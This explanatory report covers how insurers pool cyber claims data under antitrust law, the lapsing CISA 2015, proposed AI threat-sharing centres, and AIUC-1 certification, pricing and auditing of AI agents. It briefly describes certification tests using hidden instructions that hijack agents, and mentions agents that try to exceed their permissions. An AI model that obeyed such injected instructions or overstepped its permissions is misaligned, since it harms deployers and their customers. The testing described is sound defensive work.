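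The claim below and the pool are both invented, though the pool collects amounts much like those Verisk collects. The claim comes from the manufacturer with $10 million of cover. Ransomware stopped its production line for nine days and cost it $5.5 million.

| In the insurer's file | Sent to the pool | Visible to other members |
|---|---|---|
| Client's name, address and policy number | A random claim number | Nothing |
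| Maker of truck brakes in Dayton, Ohio | Manufacturing, US Midwest | Manufacturing |
| Revenue of $240 million | $100 million to $500 million | The same range |
| Attack on 14 March | First quarter | The year |
| Attacker used a known flaw in a remote-access device | Standard codes for "exploited flaw" and "remote access" | Share of claims with this cause |
| Nine days' stoppage | Nine days | Average stoppage |
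| Loss of $5.5 million, of which the insurer paid $5.25 million | Both amounts, split by type of cost | Average loss |
| Investigator's report | Nothing | Nothing |
| Price the insurer will quote at renewal | Nothing | Nothing |

Removing the name doesn't hide the client if the groups are too small. Suppose only two insurers reported a claim from a manufacturer of this size, and the pool publishes an average loss of $3.5 million. The second insurer knows that its own client lost $1.5 million, so it can calculate the other loss:

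*2 × $3.5 million − $1.5 million = $5.5 million*

If the local newspaper reported that a brake factory in Dayton shut for nine days, the second insurer now knows whose loss it was and can use that when the manufacturer's broker asks for a quote.

When five insurers each contribute one claim, each insurer can work out only the average of the other four. But an average may not hide a claim that is much larger than the others. Four losses of $100,000 and one of $5.5 million average $1.18 million, and anyone who knows that most losses are small can guess that one was very large.

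In the 1990s, US competition authorities published a rule of thumb that deals with both problems. It was part of their guidance for health care, but companies in other industries relied on it too. An exchange of price or cost data was normally legally safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each figure came from at least five contributors, none of which made up more than 25% of it. The $5.5 million claim makes up 93% of its group's total, so the pool would have to withhold that group's average or merge the group with a larger one. The authorities withdrew the guidance in 2023, partly because modern software can extract more from old, aggregated data than they had assumed. Passing the test therefore no longer guarantees that an exchange is legally safe.

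Frequent updates can also reveal the size of a single claim. If the average of 10 claims is $1 million in March and the average of 11 is $1.41 million in April, the new claim must be about $5.5 million. The pool could avoid this by publishing once a year or adding claims in batches.

These protections reduce what members can learn. Verisk's *Strength in numbers* reports that the Cyber Data Exchange holds data on over 100,000 policies and 1,000 claims, though the figures are undated and the pool may have grown. If 1,000 claims were divided among 20 industries and 5 revenue ranges, each group would average 10 claims, and many would have far fewer. A pool of that size can show how often manufacturers claim, but probably not whether a particular brand of firewall makes a difference.

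### Past losses and future prices

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The agreement doesn't have to be written, and a court may infer one from a conversation between competitors and what they did afterwards.

At a meeting of insurers, one might say, "Flaws in remote-access devices caused 12% of our ransomware claims last year." This is a fact about past losses that helps every insurer estimate its own risk, and helps small insurers most. If an insurer says, "We'll raise manufacturers' premiums by 20% in January," the remark is dangerous even if nobody replies, because a rival that had planned to keep its prices unchanged may now raise them too. An insurer that says, "None of us should insure anyone who uses these devices," is proposing a joint refusal to sell.

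Verisk's summaries include the average premium per dollar of cover, which is price information. But a third party averages the figures, and they describe policies already sold, so insurers can't easily use them to coordinate next year's prices. The risk of coordination would grow if the figures were recent or if only a few insurers sold that kind of cover.

Insurers have more freedom than most industries because of the McCarran-Ferguson Act. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that insurance sold across state lines was interstate commerce, which exposed insurers to federal antitrust law. Many had pooled loss records and set rates together, with the states supervising them, and in 1945 Congress passed the Act to preserve the states' role. It exempts conduct from federal antitrust law on three conditions:

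1. The conduct is part of "the business of insurance".
2. State law regulates it.
3. It does not involve a boycott, coercion or intimidation.

For the first condition, courts ask whether the conduct spreads policyholders' risk, whether it is integral to the relationship between insurer and policyholder, and whether it involves only insurance companies. In *Union Labor Life v. Pireno* (1982), an insurer asked a committee of chiropractors to judge whether other chiropractors' fees were reasonable. The Supreme Court refused the exemption, partly because the committee's members worked outside the insurance industry. A security vendor that helps insurers judge clients' defences would face a similar problem.

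The exemption also leaves state antitrust law in place. California voters, for instance, made insurers subject to the state's antitrust law in 1988. Congress narrowed the federal exemption in 2021 by withdrawing most of it from health insurers, but let them continue to compile historical loss data together and draft optional standard policy forms.

### Hartford Fire v. California

The leading case on the boycott exception concerned general liability insurance. In 1988, states (eventually 19) and many private claimants began suing insurers, US and London reinsurers, brokers and ISO, then an association of about 1,400 insurers. ISO supplied both the standard forms and the pooled loss data needed to price policies written on them.

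Four large insurers, including Hartford Fire, wanted narrower policy forms. The existing forms covered injuries that happened during the policy year, even if the victim sued decades later. The four wanted to cover only claims made during the year, exclude pollution and limit what they paid for legal defence. Other ISO members resisted. According to the claimants, the four then got reinsurers, with some brokers' help, to threaten to withhold reinsurance unless ISO changed its forms. The claimants also alleged that ISO agreed to stop collecting data for an older form, which would have made it hard for any insurer to keep selling it.

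When the case reached the Supreme Court in 1993, the justices had to decide what counted as a boycott. Justice Scalia, writing for a majority, explained the term using the example of Charles Boycott, the English land agent in Ireland it was named after. If Boycott's tenants had only agreed not to renew their leases until he lowered the rent, they would have been bargaining together over lease terms. Their action was a boycott because they also refused to sell him food and do other business with him, using unrelated transactions to pressure him over the rent.

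Under this definition, insurers that jointly refuse to sell a policy except on certain terms are not engaged in a boycott, and the federal exemption may still protect them. They may lose that protection if they refuse other business to force those terms on somebody. The majority found that several claims alleged enough to proceed. According to one, London reinsurers had threatened to stop reinsuring any US insurer that kept writing the older kind of policy, which could have affected much more than the disputed policies. The Court also voted five to four to let claims proceed against the London reinsurers for conduct abroad that was meant to affect the US market.

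The Court decided only that the case could continue, and the defendants later settled, so no trial established what happened. Insurers still depend on reinsurance, so reinsurers that agree on a requirement can impose it on insurers that never agreed to it.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 separately allows private companies to exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes without breaking antitrust law. An indicator might be the address an attacker used, a sample of malware or a method of getting past a login screen. The Act expressly does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of price information, customer lists or plans for future competition.

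The protection covers threat data from a claim more clearly than loss data. Its definition of an indicator includes the actual harm an incident caused, so an insurer could argue that a nine-day stoppage counts. But the exchange must also have a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting a computer system or its data, and calculating next year's premium probably doesn't qualify. A claims pool therefore has to rely mainly on the McCarran-Ferguson exemption and on sharing only old, aggregated figures.

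As of early December 2026, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) was due to expire on 11 December. It first expired on 30 September 2025 and has lapsed twice, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress renewed it retroactively in February 2026 (Brown, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026), then extended it by a few more weeks in a government funding bill in September. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a longer renewal because he wants it to address free speech.

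MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. The Senate had not begun debating its own version when 35 business associations wrote in support of the extension on 1 November. At the end of November, CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported no agreement on the next funding bill. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House was preparing for a funding bill that would run to 31 March. Such a bill would keep the Act in force only if Congress included another extension, as it did in September.

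The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warns that exchanges of threat information between companies "may collapse" without the Act's explicit authorisations. That seems too pessimistic if antitrust is the only concern, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical threat data was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But companies would also lose the Act's protection from lawsuits over monitoring and sharing, and their lawyers might well tell them to stop sharing.

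### The Insurance Ireland case

A data pool can harm competition by keeping rivals out, even if it hides its contributors perfectly. Insurance Ireland, a trade association, runs Insurance Link, a database of past claims that insurers use to detect fraud. For example, a motor insurer can check whether someone claiming for a neck injury has already claimed for it elsewhere.

The European Commission opened an investigation into Insurance Ireland in 2019. In 2021 it reached the preliminary view that Insurance Ireland had arbitrarily delayed or denied access to its claims database for companies with a legitimate interest in joining. A newcomer without the database would find it harder to spot false claims, so it would have higher costs than established insurers and might stay out of Ireland. Irish drivers would then have fewer insurers to choose from.

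In 2022 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Insurance Ireland without deciding whether the association had broken the law. Companies can now use the database without joining the association. Insurance Ireland also agreed to publish objective criteria for access, process applications independently, charge fair fees and allow appeals.

The owner of a cyber claims pool could face the same complaint if insurers came to need the pool to compete. CyberAcuView's founders planned to invite other direct writers of cyber insurance as associate members, according to IA Magazine. Managing general agents such as Resilience might want access too, since they often set the price. A pool could reasonably require applicants to contribute data and protect what they receive, but in Europe its owners' wish to avoid another competitor would be a poor reason to refuse access. An insurer in a European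 pool also can't rely on McCarran-Ferguson, and the EU's special exemption for insurers' joint loss statistics expired in 2017.

### When a coalition agrees on a condition of cover

Suppose six insurers and a security vendor form a coalition. Their pooled claims show that clients without multifactor authentication on remote logins have twice as many ransomware losses as similar clients that use it. The coalition publishes the finding. Four insurers then make multifactor authentication a condition of cover, one charges clients without it 30% more, and one ignores the finding. This is probably lawful, even though four insurers end up with the same rule, because each insurer made its decision separately.

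Suppose instead that the six agree not to insure any client without multifactor authentication, which makes it a term of their policies. If state law regulates those policies, the federal exemption might protect the agreement. After *Hartford Fire*, the agreement might not count as a boycott, since the insurers refuse only the policy whose terms are at issue. If they also refused to renew such a client's property insurance until it complied, that would look much more like a boycott. The vendor's part in the agreement would weaken their claim to the exemption either way. A state attorney general could still sue under state law, and in Europe the insurers would need to show that the agreement benefited customers enough to outweigh the lost competition.

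The insurers could reasonably argue that multifactor authentication prevents losses and that many companies sell it, but this argument would be much weaker if they named one vendor's product.

Say the manufacturer pays $60,000 a year for security software that works well, and the coalition's vendor charges $90,000 for a similar product. If only one of the six insurers insists on the $90,000 product, the manufacturer's broker can go to the other five. If all six insist, the manufacturer may have to switch, and the vendor can charge more because its customers would lose their insurance if they left. Rival vendors could argue that the six insurers had joined the vendor in shutting them out of the market. The McCarran-Ferguson exemption would be very difficult to claim because the vendor doesn't sell insurance. A court would probably ask how much of the cyber insurance market the six covered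 and whether they had evidence that no other product worked as well.

An insurer takes less risk if it makes its own separate deal with the vendor. US courts generally judge such a deal by its effect on competition, and a discount for using the product is easier to defend than a refusal to insure anyone who doesn't. Marsh's Cyber Catalyst largely avoided this problem because its eight insurers voted independently, they named competing products, and each client had to negotiate terms with an individual insurer. CrowdStrike has not announced a condition of this kind for QuiltWorks.

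The safest condition describes what a product has to do. For example, an insurer could require software that isolates an infected computer within five minutes and accept any product that passes an independent test.

### Consent, confidentiality and privilege

Competition law and duties to the manufacturer both restrict what information reaches an insurer. Those duties apply to the manufacturer's security vendor, which holds the telemetry, and to the investigator who writes the account of the attack.

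The vendor needs the manufacturer's consent to access its systems. According to Geltzer (2025), in *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire*, the 2015 Act lets a company monitor another company's systems for cybersecurity purposes with that company's authorisation and written consent. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* points out that some monitoring might break wiretapping or surveillance rules without the Act. But the manufacturer may have agreed to monitoring only so that the vendor could stop attacks. If the manufacturer wants its insurer to see the results, the consent should name the insurer, list the data and state whether the insurer may use them for pricing, claims or pooling.

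A confidentiality clause can block the transfer even if the vendor removes the manufacturer's name, because many contracts restrict what a vendor may do with customer data in any form. The manufacturer can waive its own rights but not those of its suppliers, whose confidential drawings may be in the stolen files, and it must still follow privacy law on its employees' data.

The investigator's report raises a different problem, legal privilege, which lets a client keep certain communications and documents from its opponents in a lawsuit. After an attack, the manufacturer's lawyers often hire the investigator so that privilege may protect the report. Suppose the report notes that the manufacturer had ignored a patch for 41 days. The insurer would want that fact to decide the claim, a pool would want it to study how delays in patching affect losses, and a customer suing over late brake deliveries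 would want it as evidence.

Courts don't always accept that a breach report is privileged. The security firm Mandiant wrote a report on Capital One's 2019 data breach, and in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give it to customers who were suing. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons even without the threat of a lawsuit. Capital One had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

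If the manufacturer gives its insurer the full report, a claimant may argue that doing so waived the privilege. Some courts accept that a company and its insurer have a common interest in defending a lawsuit, but this is harder to argue when the two are disputing whether the policy covers the loss. The manufacturer can't simply refuse to cooperate, because cyber policies usually oblige it to help the insurer investigate.

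The 2015 Act helps with a narrow part of this. Geltzer explains that a company doesn't waive privilege by sharing threat indicators under the Act. The investigator could therefore pass on the attacker's address and a sample of the malware with the manufacturer's permission. The 41 days would be harder to fit into the definition of an indicator.

The manufacturer's lawyers could ask for two documents. A short factual record for the insurer would state the date, how the attacker got in, the length of the stoppage and the costs. A privileged report would contain the investigator's opinions and the lawyers' questions. The insurer could send the coded facts to a pool. The protection would be incomplete, because a claimant can usually find out the underlying facts by questioning the manufacturer's staff under oath. The factual record would also leave out some of what an insurer most wants to know,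 such as why nobody installed the patch.

### Plans for an AI ISAC

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) devoted to AI security. Existing ISACs serve sectors such as health or energy, and Cybersecurity Dive describes the proposed center as the first for a particular technology. AI developers would probably use it to warn one another and the government about attacks and about weaknesses in their models.

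The plan for an AI information-sharing centre has progressed slowly. On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, described it as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and had no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). A draft memo on how to set it up was circulating among government departments at the time, and it is unclear how far they have got since. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the IT industry's information-sharing centre, had already argued against creating a new body.

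The government has moved faster on software flaws. In July it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run by the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency and the Pentagon. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure send it flaws found with AI, and engineers check the reports, remove duplicates and help decide what to fix first. The White House would not name the participating companies, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). Gold Eagle handles flaws, so it would give insurers little information about losses even if they joined. It also depends on the 2015 Act, according to the industry groups that lobbied for September's extension.

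A private proposal comes closer to what an insurer would want. In August, more than 120 organisations in NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance published plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Companies would confidentially report incidents and near misses involving AI, and SAFE would turn them into tests and guidance for everyone. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* lists independent governance among SAFE's draft principles, with no single vendor able to control the findings. Near-miss reports would be especially useful to insurers, because an agent that tries to exceed its permissions and fails produces no claim.

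Neither the official accounts of the AI ISAC nor SAFE's draft principles specify whether insurers may join. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) want Congress to renew the 2015 Act for the long term so that an AI ISAC can operate. They also propose a separate AI incident database for the insurance industry, modelled on CyberAcuView. Keeping the two separate may suit both developers and insurers. An AI developer would be less candid about a near miss if its own underwriter could hear about it, and an insurer that only wants to know how often agents exceed their permissions doesn't need the developer's name.

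Developers may also hesitate for legal reasons. An earlier federal council for critical infrastructure gave its members protections that let them discuss incidents as a group without worrying about antitrust law or regulators. The Department of Homeland Security left these protections out of the council's replacement, ANCHOR-CI, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. In November the White House's AI task force was still discussing how to get infrastructure companies to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Insurers can already join FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information-sharing center, and get warnings about AI-enabled attacks through it.

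## Standards and audits for insuring AI agents

Insurers have very few claims involving AI agents to pool, and an agent may have changed a lot by the time an insurer settles a claim. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) tests agents before insurers cover them, so that insurers can use the test results in place of some of the missing claims data. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, and its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance and standards "go hand-in-hand". It has since raised $40 million, according to a consultant's second-hand account (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

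### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC writes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and updates it every quarter. Sensiba, an audit firm, says that AIUC developed the standard with the research organisation MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and a Stanford laboratory, and that a consortium of more than 250 security executives backs it. It is unclear whether the consortium can overrule AIUC on the wording.

The standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society. Some requirements are technical. To limit hallucinations (plausible statements that a model has made up), a company needs filters that check the agent's answers against source material, and citations that users can see. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* also lists logs of the agent's actions and outputs, a clear notice to users that they are dealing with AI, and guardrails against using the agent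 for cyberattacks. The logs would help insurers investigate claims.

Trout and colleagues, in a comparison led by AIUC's own staff, set AIUC-1 beside three alternatives. (The ISO in this table is the International Organization for Standardization, not the Verisk unit that drafts policy forms.)

| Standard | Publisher | Revised | Certificate | Treatment of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | ISO | Every few years | Yes | No mention; a general duty to define checks |
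| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, a US government agency | Every few years | No | Recommended safeguards |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Unknown | Yes | A general check on outputs |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Quarterly | Yes | Specific safeguards and a test to pass |

The comparison concedes that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome than the others, and "something of a moving target". The argument for accepting these drawbacks is that the technology changes quickly. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate it grows by nearly 70% between quarterly revisions and eightfold in a year, so a standard fixed for five years would have to be very general to remain valid.

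AIUC-1 has no controls for the developers of the underlying models. A company can certify an agent it built on another developer's model, but the certificate provides little information about how that developer tests or secures the model.

### One agent from test to policy

ElevenLabs makes voice agents that other companies use for customer support, sales and scheduling. In February 2026 it became the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). The usual route to such a policy has five steps:

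1. The company decides which agents to certify. The Cloud Security Alliance says most start with their riskiest, such as those with the most autonomy or the most sensitive data.
2. AIUC reviews the company's policies, documents and safeguards, and helps it fix any gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of test scenarios modelled on real failures, such as invented answers and hidden instructions that hijack an agent.
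4. An outside auditor examines the evidence. Sensiba says this includes the code, configuration and logs of the live system.
5. AIUC issues the certificate, and insurers use the test results to decide whether to cover the agent and on what terms.

The Cloud Security Alliance estimates that the whole assessment takes four to eight weeks. AIUC then repeats the technical tests every quarter. Schellman, which audited the software company UiPath for its certification, describes its job as collecting and reporting evidence, while AIUC runs the tests and issues the certificate. The standards body BSI audits other applicants' organisational controls.

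ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. AIUC announced that the agents could now be insured "just like any other employee". Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) mentions a property company that tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee but had to buy a special policy instead.

It is unclear who would pay a claim on the ElevenLabs policy, or how much. AIUC credits "leading insurers" without naming them. Some competitors are more specific about limits: Armilla AI (2026), for example, offers up to $25 million per organisation, backed by the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Armilla also tests models before covering them, but it checks a client's risk management against international standards rather than its own. Newsmax reports that it refuses to cover anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health.

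### From test results to a premium

An underwriter can use the certificate simply as a reason to look at an application sooner. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to go further and put test scores into the price, using a formula that in words is:

*premium = (cost per incident × chance of an incident per use × number of uses × adjustments for design, sector and accumulation risk) ÷ (1 − profit margin)*

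In an invented example, a bank's voice agent takes a million calls a year. Tests suggest one costly mistake in every 200,000 calls, at an average cost of $8,000, so the insurer expects five mistakes and $40,000 of losses a year. It multiplies the expected losses by 0.9 for good safeguards, 1.5 because wrong financial advice can bring in regulators, and 1.2 for accumulation risk. With a profit margin of 10% of the premium, the premium is $72,000. A real premium would also have to cover the insurer's running costs, which the formula leaves out.

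The failure rate is difficult to establish by testing. If an agent passes all of *n* independent tests, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After a perfect score on 5,835 tests, the rate could therefore still be as high as about 1 in 1,950. For the bank, that would mean more than 500 mistakes a year and losses of $4.1 million, a hundred times the insurer's estimate. If the tests were spread evenly over 14 categories, they would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 140 for any one category. Confirming a rate of 1 in 200,000 would take about 600,000 tests without a failure.

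AIUC's tests are also much harsher than ordinary calls, so an agent may fail less often in normal use than in testing. But an attacker who finds one method that works can use it repeatedly. To deal with this, Trout and colleagues use realistic trial runs to estimate how often the agent fails, and adversarial tests to estimate how bad a failure could be. This is better than pricing by the client's revenue alone, but the price for rare failures still depends heavily on the underwriter's judgement.

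Policy wording could undo much of the benefit. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that originate in another company's underlying model, including its hallucinations, because a handful of developers supply the models for most agents, which creates accumulation risk. Under such an exclusion, if the bank's agent quoted a mortgage rate that does not exist, the insurer would pay if the bank had given the agent an old price list, but not if the model had invented the rate. To find the cause, an investigator could ask the model the same question without the bank's software, but the model may answer differently the second time. It isn't clear whether the ElevenLabs policy has such an exclusion.

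### Eight components, and why insurers may not build them

Standards are one of eight components in the plan Trout and colleagues published in July 2026. Its 37 authors include four from AIUC, four from the insurer QBE, three from the broker Aon, and one each from the insurer Generali, Moody's Analytics, RAND, Anthropic and OpenAI. Others work at universities and AI policy institutes. Except for the lead author, Cristian Trout of AIUC, the authors don't necessarily endorse every claim, and neither do their employers.

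| Component | Requests to insurers | Requests to others |
|---|---|---|
| Incident data | Pool records of AI incidents | Governments: make companies disclose severe incidents |
| Accumulation risk | Track exposure to AI; fund safety research | Risk modellers: estimate losses from AI catastrophes |
| Standards | Take certification into account | Reinsurers: press insurers to do so. Advisory bodies: accredit auditors |
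| Contracts | Cover AI losses by name, with clear definitions | Advisory bodies: draft model wording. Regulators: set an end date for silent cover |
| Choice of clients | Test agents and ask who manages them | Advisory bodies: write common forms and a scoring scheme |
| Pricing | Use test scores, safeguards and volume of use | Risk modellers: help price accumulation risk |
| Monitoring | Retest agents and help clients fix them | None; insurers should seek usage data from AI developers |
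| Incidents and claims | Line up AI specialists; train claims staff | Reinsurers: encourage or require structured reports on major claims. Governments: make voluntary reporting easier |

The goal is cover worth billions of dollars for a single company by 2030. Current policies reach about $50 million.

Trout and colleagues expect competition between insurers to be an obstacle. Some components are public goods, which benefit insurers whether or not they helped pay for them. Suppose research into how failures spread between agents costs $10 million and would save each of 20 insurers $1 million. Together they would gain a net $10 million, but no insurer would spend $10 million alone to save $1 million, and each would prefer to let the other 19 pay.

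Other components are of little use alone. An insurer can't enforce an exclusion for faulty models unless its clients keep detailed logs. Clients have little reason to keep logs until a standard requires them and insurers reward clients for meeting it. Insurers, in turn, want claims data before they offer a reward. Whoever acts first therefore bears a cost that benefits the others.

Insurers that require quarterly tests also risk losing clients, as they do when they require other costly security measures. The plan is therefore for reinsurers to set minimum requirements, since they can press many insurers at once. Given the antitrust ruling in *Hartford Fire*, each reinsurer would be wise to set its requirements separately. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that competition law limits coordination and prefer that reinsurers, industry bodies and regulators organise it.

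They also argue that good underwriting reduces losses. As evidence, they cite the gap between the best and worst quarters of large US cyber insurers, measured by the share of premiums spent on claims, which grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware surged. This is weak evidence because sorting insurers by their results guarantees a gap even if they differ only in luck, and a year with more large claims will widen it. It would be more convincing to show that insurers that required better security before 2020 spent a smaller share of premiums on claims that year.

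Malpractice insurance offers a better precedent. From the 1980s, US anaesthetists and their insurers studied closed malpractice claims to find out what was killing patients. Insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted the resulting practices, and anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better monitoring equipment explains part of the fall. Insurers may learn less from old claims involving AI agents, because this year's agents may fail in different ways from last year's, while patients' bodies stayed the same.

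### Underwriters Laboratories

AI insurers' favourite precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL). In the 1890s electric lighting was spreading through American cities and starting fires in insured buildings. William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, set up UL in Chicago with insurers' money. Trout and colleagues say, less exactly, that property insurers founded it in 1894 to deal with these fires. UL wrote standards, tested products and let makers of approved products display its mark. Insurers and shops came to expect the mark, and electrical codes began to require products certified by an approved laboratory. UL stopped depending on insurers' money long ago, and its testing business is now a listed company.

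One recent success that Trout and colleagues mention is a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking. UL published a standard for the device in 1996, and the US electrical code required it from 1999. US home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. The device probably accounts for only part of the fall, because the code applies mainly to new wiring and homes became safer in other ways during those 23 years. Insurers had also stopped funding UL before it published the standard, so this example is better evidence for technical standards than for insurers' involvement in them.

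AI agents resemble early electricity in some respects. They are a new hazard that appears in every kind of business, most buyers can't judge them for themselves, and insurers need a quick way to tell a safe product from a dangerous one.

A company can change an AI agent's instructions, tools or underlying model the day after certification, whereas a certified lamp keeps the same wiring as the one UL tested. An agent's safety also depends more on how it is deployed. One that summarises documents safely could do great damage if somebody gave it permission to make payments. Once a standard has closed one route into an agent, attackers will look for another, while electrical faults don't adapt to the tests. Trout and colleagues admit that the pace of change is the biggest difference, and they propose revising the standard and repeating the tests much more often than UL did.

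### One company with several jobs

UL's early backers were insurers that competed with each other and lost money when approved products caught fire. AIUC combines jobs that UL kept apart from insurance. It writes the standard, helps applicants to meet it, tests them, issues the certificate and offers the insurance. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a software quality website, warns readers that the standard is a commercial initiative "driven by a single (small) company". (Marsh ran Cyber Catalyst for profit too, but left the voting to eight insurers.)

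AIUC replies that insurance gives it a reason to be honest. Kvist told Fortune that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk, because the insurer tracks what goes wrong and can insist on improvements. AIUC said in Reinsurance News that the price and availability of its cover depend directly on audit results, so safer agents get better terms. PYMNTS reports that AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, responding to the suggestion that warnings about AI losses are a way to sell policies, said businesses can't adopt AI unless they know somebody has measured and managed the risk.

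The strength of this reply depends on who pays the claims. A lenient certificate would cost AIUC money if it paid them itself, but it has less incentive to be strict if it earns a commission and other insurers pay. At a commission of, say, 15%, the bank's $72,000 policy would earn AIUC $10,800 however many mistakes the AI agent made. The insurers would eventually notice bad results and withdraw, but perhaps only after AIUC had collected commissions for several years.

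Outside auditors add a little independence. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor and gives no advice, but AIUC both helps applicants fix their weaknesses and tests whether the fixes worked. It is also unclear whether anyone other than AIUC accredits the auditors.

Trout and colleagues disclose the conflict in their comparison of standards. They count three AIUC employees among the authors, although four give it as their affiliation. They say they judged all four standards by the same criteria, using only the published texts, and had co-authors from elsewhere review the section. Not all the reviewers are complete outsiders, since a web page in AIUC's name lists both the second author, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, and a security executive at Anthropic as technical contributors to AIUC-1.

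The standard may still be good. AIUC could settle much of the argument by publishing how many agents fail its tests, how much of each loss it bears, and whether certified agents cause fewer claims.

### When insurance makes clients safer

Insurance can make a client careless as well as careful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes a way to predict which effect will win. One has to ask what stops companies from taking enough care without insurance, and then whether insurers are able and willing to correct it by more than cover encourages carelessness. (Trout works for AIUC, but other organisations funded the research.)

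A common obstacle is that a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose an AI developer with $2 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm to outsiders, and a $30 million safety programme would halve that chance. The programme would cut the expected harm from $100 million a year to $50 million, so its benefit to society would far exceed its cost. But because the developer can lose only its $2 billion, the programme would cut its own expected loss by just $10 million, which gives it a financial reason to reject the programme.

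Suppose the law makes the developer buy $10 billion of cover, and the premium reflects the risk. Paying for the programme then cuts the premium by about $50 million, which leaves the developer better off. This works only if the insurer can check whether the programme exists and sets the premium accordingly. With a flat premium, the developer would save nothing and have even less reason to pay for the programme than before.

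Trout lists other problems that insurance might correct, including races for market share, hopes of a government rescue, and overconfident founders. Another is that developers have less reason to fund safety research because they can't keep competitors from using the results. Whether insurers correct these problems depends on the type of client, risk and insurer, and on how the insurance market works.

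Insurance has the most potential to discipline companies over catastrophes that harm people other than their customers. Customers can leave if a product is bad, which already gives its maker a reason to be careful, but a stranger whose hospital loses power has no such influence. By Trout's reasoning, insurance adds relatively little discipline in AIUC's present business, because when a voice agent gives a customer wrong information, the loss is usually small and the customer can complain or leave. Trout and colleagues treat such policies as a "proving ground" for insuring the developers of frontier models later.

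For those developers, Trout recommends that governments require only catastrophe insurance. A single specialised insurer would cover a few large developers, ideally as a mutual, owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents and so have good reason to inspect their safety work. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else, because the developer would still carry its own risk.

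US nuclear operators also link insurance to inspections. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they formed an institute through which their experts inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer gives discounts to plants with good results. Serious incidents became much rarer, but a government regulator also inspects the plants and can shut them down, so it is hard to tell how much insurance contributed.

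Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse of AI, and that insurance can even encourage crime when criminals expect an insurer to pay. A mutual could press a developer to secure its models against misuse, but it would have no influence over a criminal who uses another model.

### Auditing the developers

An insurer that covers the bank's agent knows from the AIUC-1 certificate how the bank set it up, but little about the model inside. An audit of the model's developer could supply that information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside experts to examine a developer's whole organisation, including models it uses only internally, how it protects them from theft, and how its managers make decisions about safety. They define four levels of assurance:

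- **Level 1** is the best current practice. Auditors rely largely on what the developer gives them and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information and a wider view of the company. The authors recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **Levels 3 and 4** would leave progressively less to trust. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer. Nobody can yet do audits at either level.

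For AIUC-1, AIUC tests one product against a fixed list and passes or fails it, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and report how confident they are. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. This would be more useful to an insurer than a certificate with months left to run.

Their rules on independence are stricter than anything AIUC has announced. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and answer to a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke their accreditation. Its model is the board that oversees the auditors of US listed companies. The authors also want to find ways of paying auditors that don't depend so much on the companies they audit. (Two of the authors work at AIUC and one at UL Solutions, and several also contributed to the July plan,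 so the two documents are not independent support for each other.)

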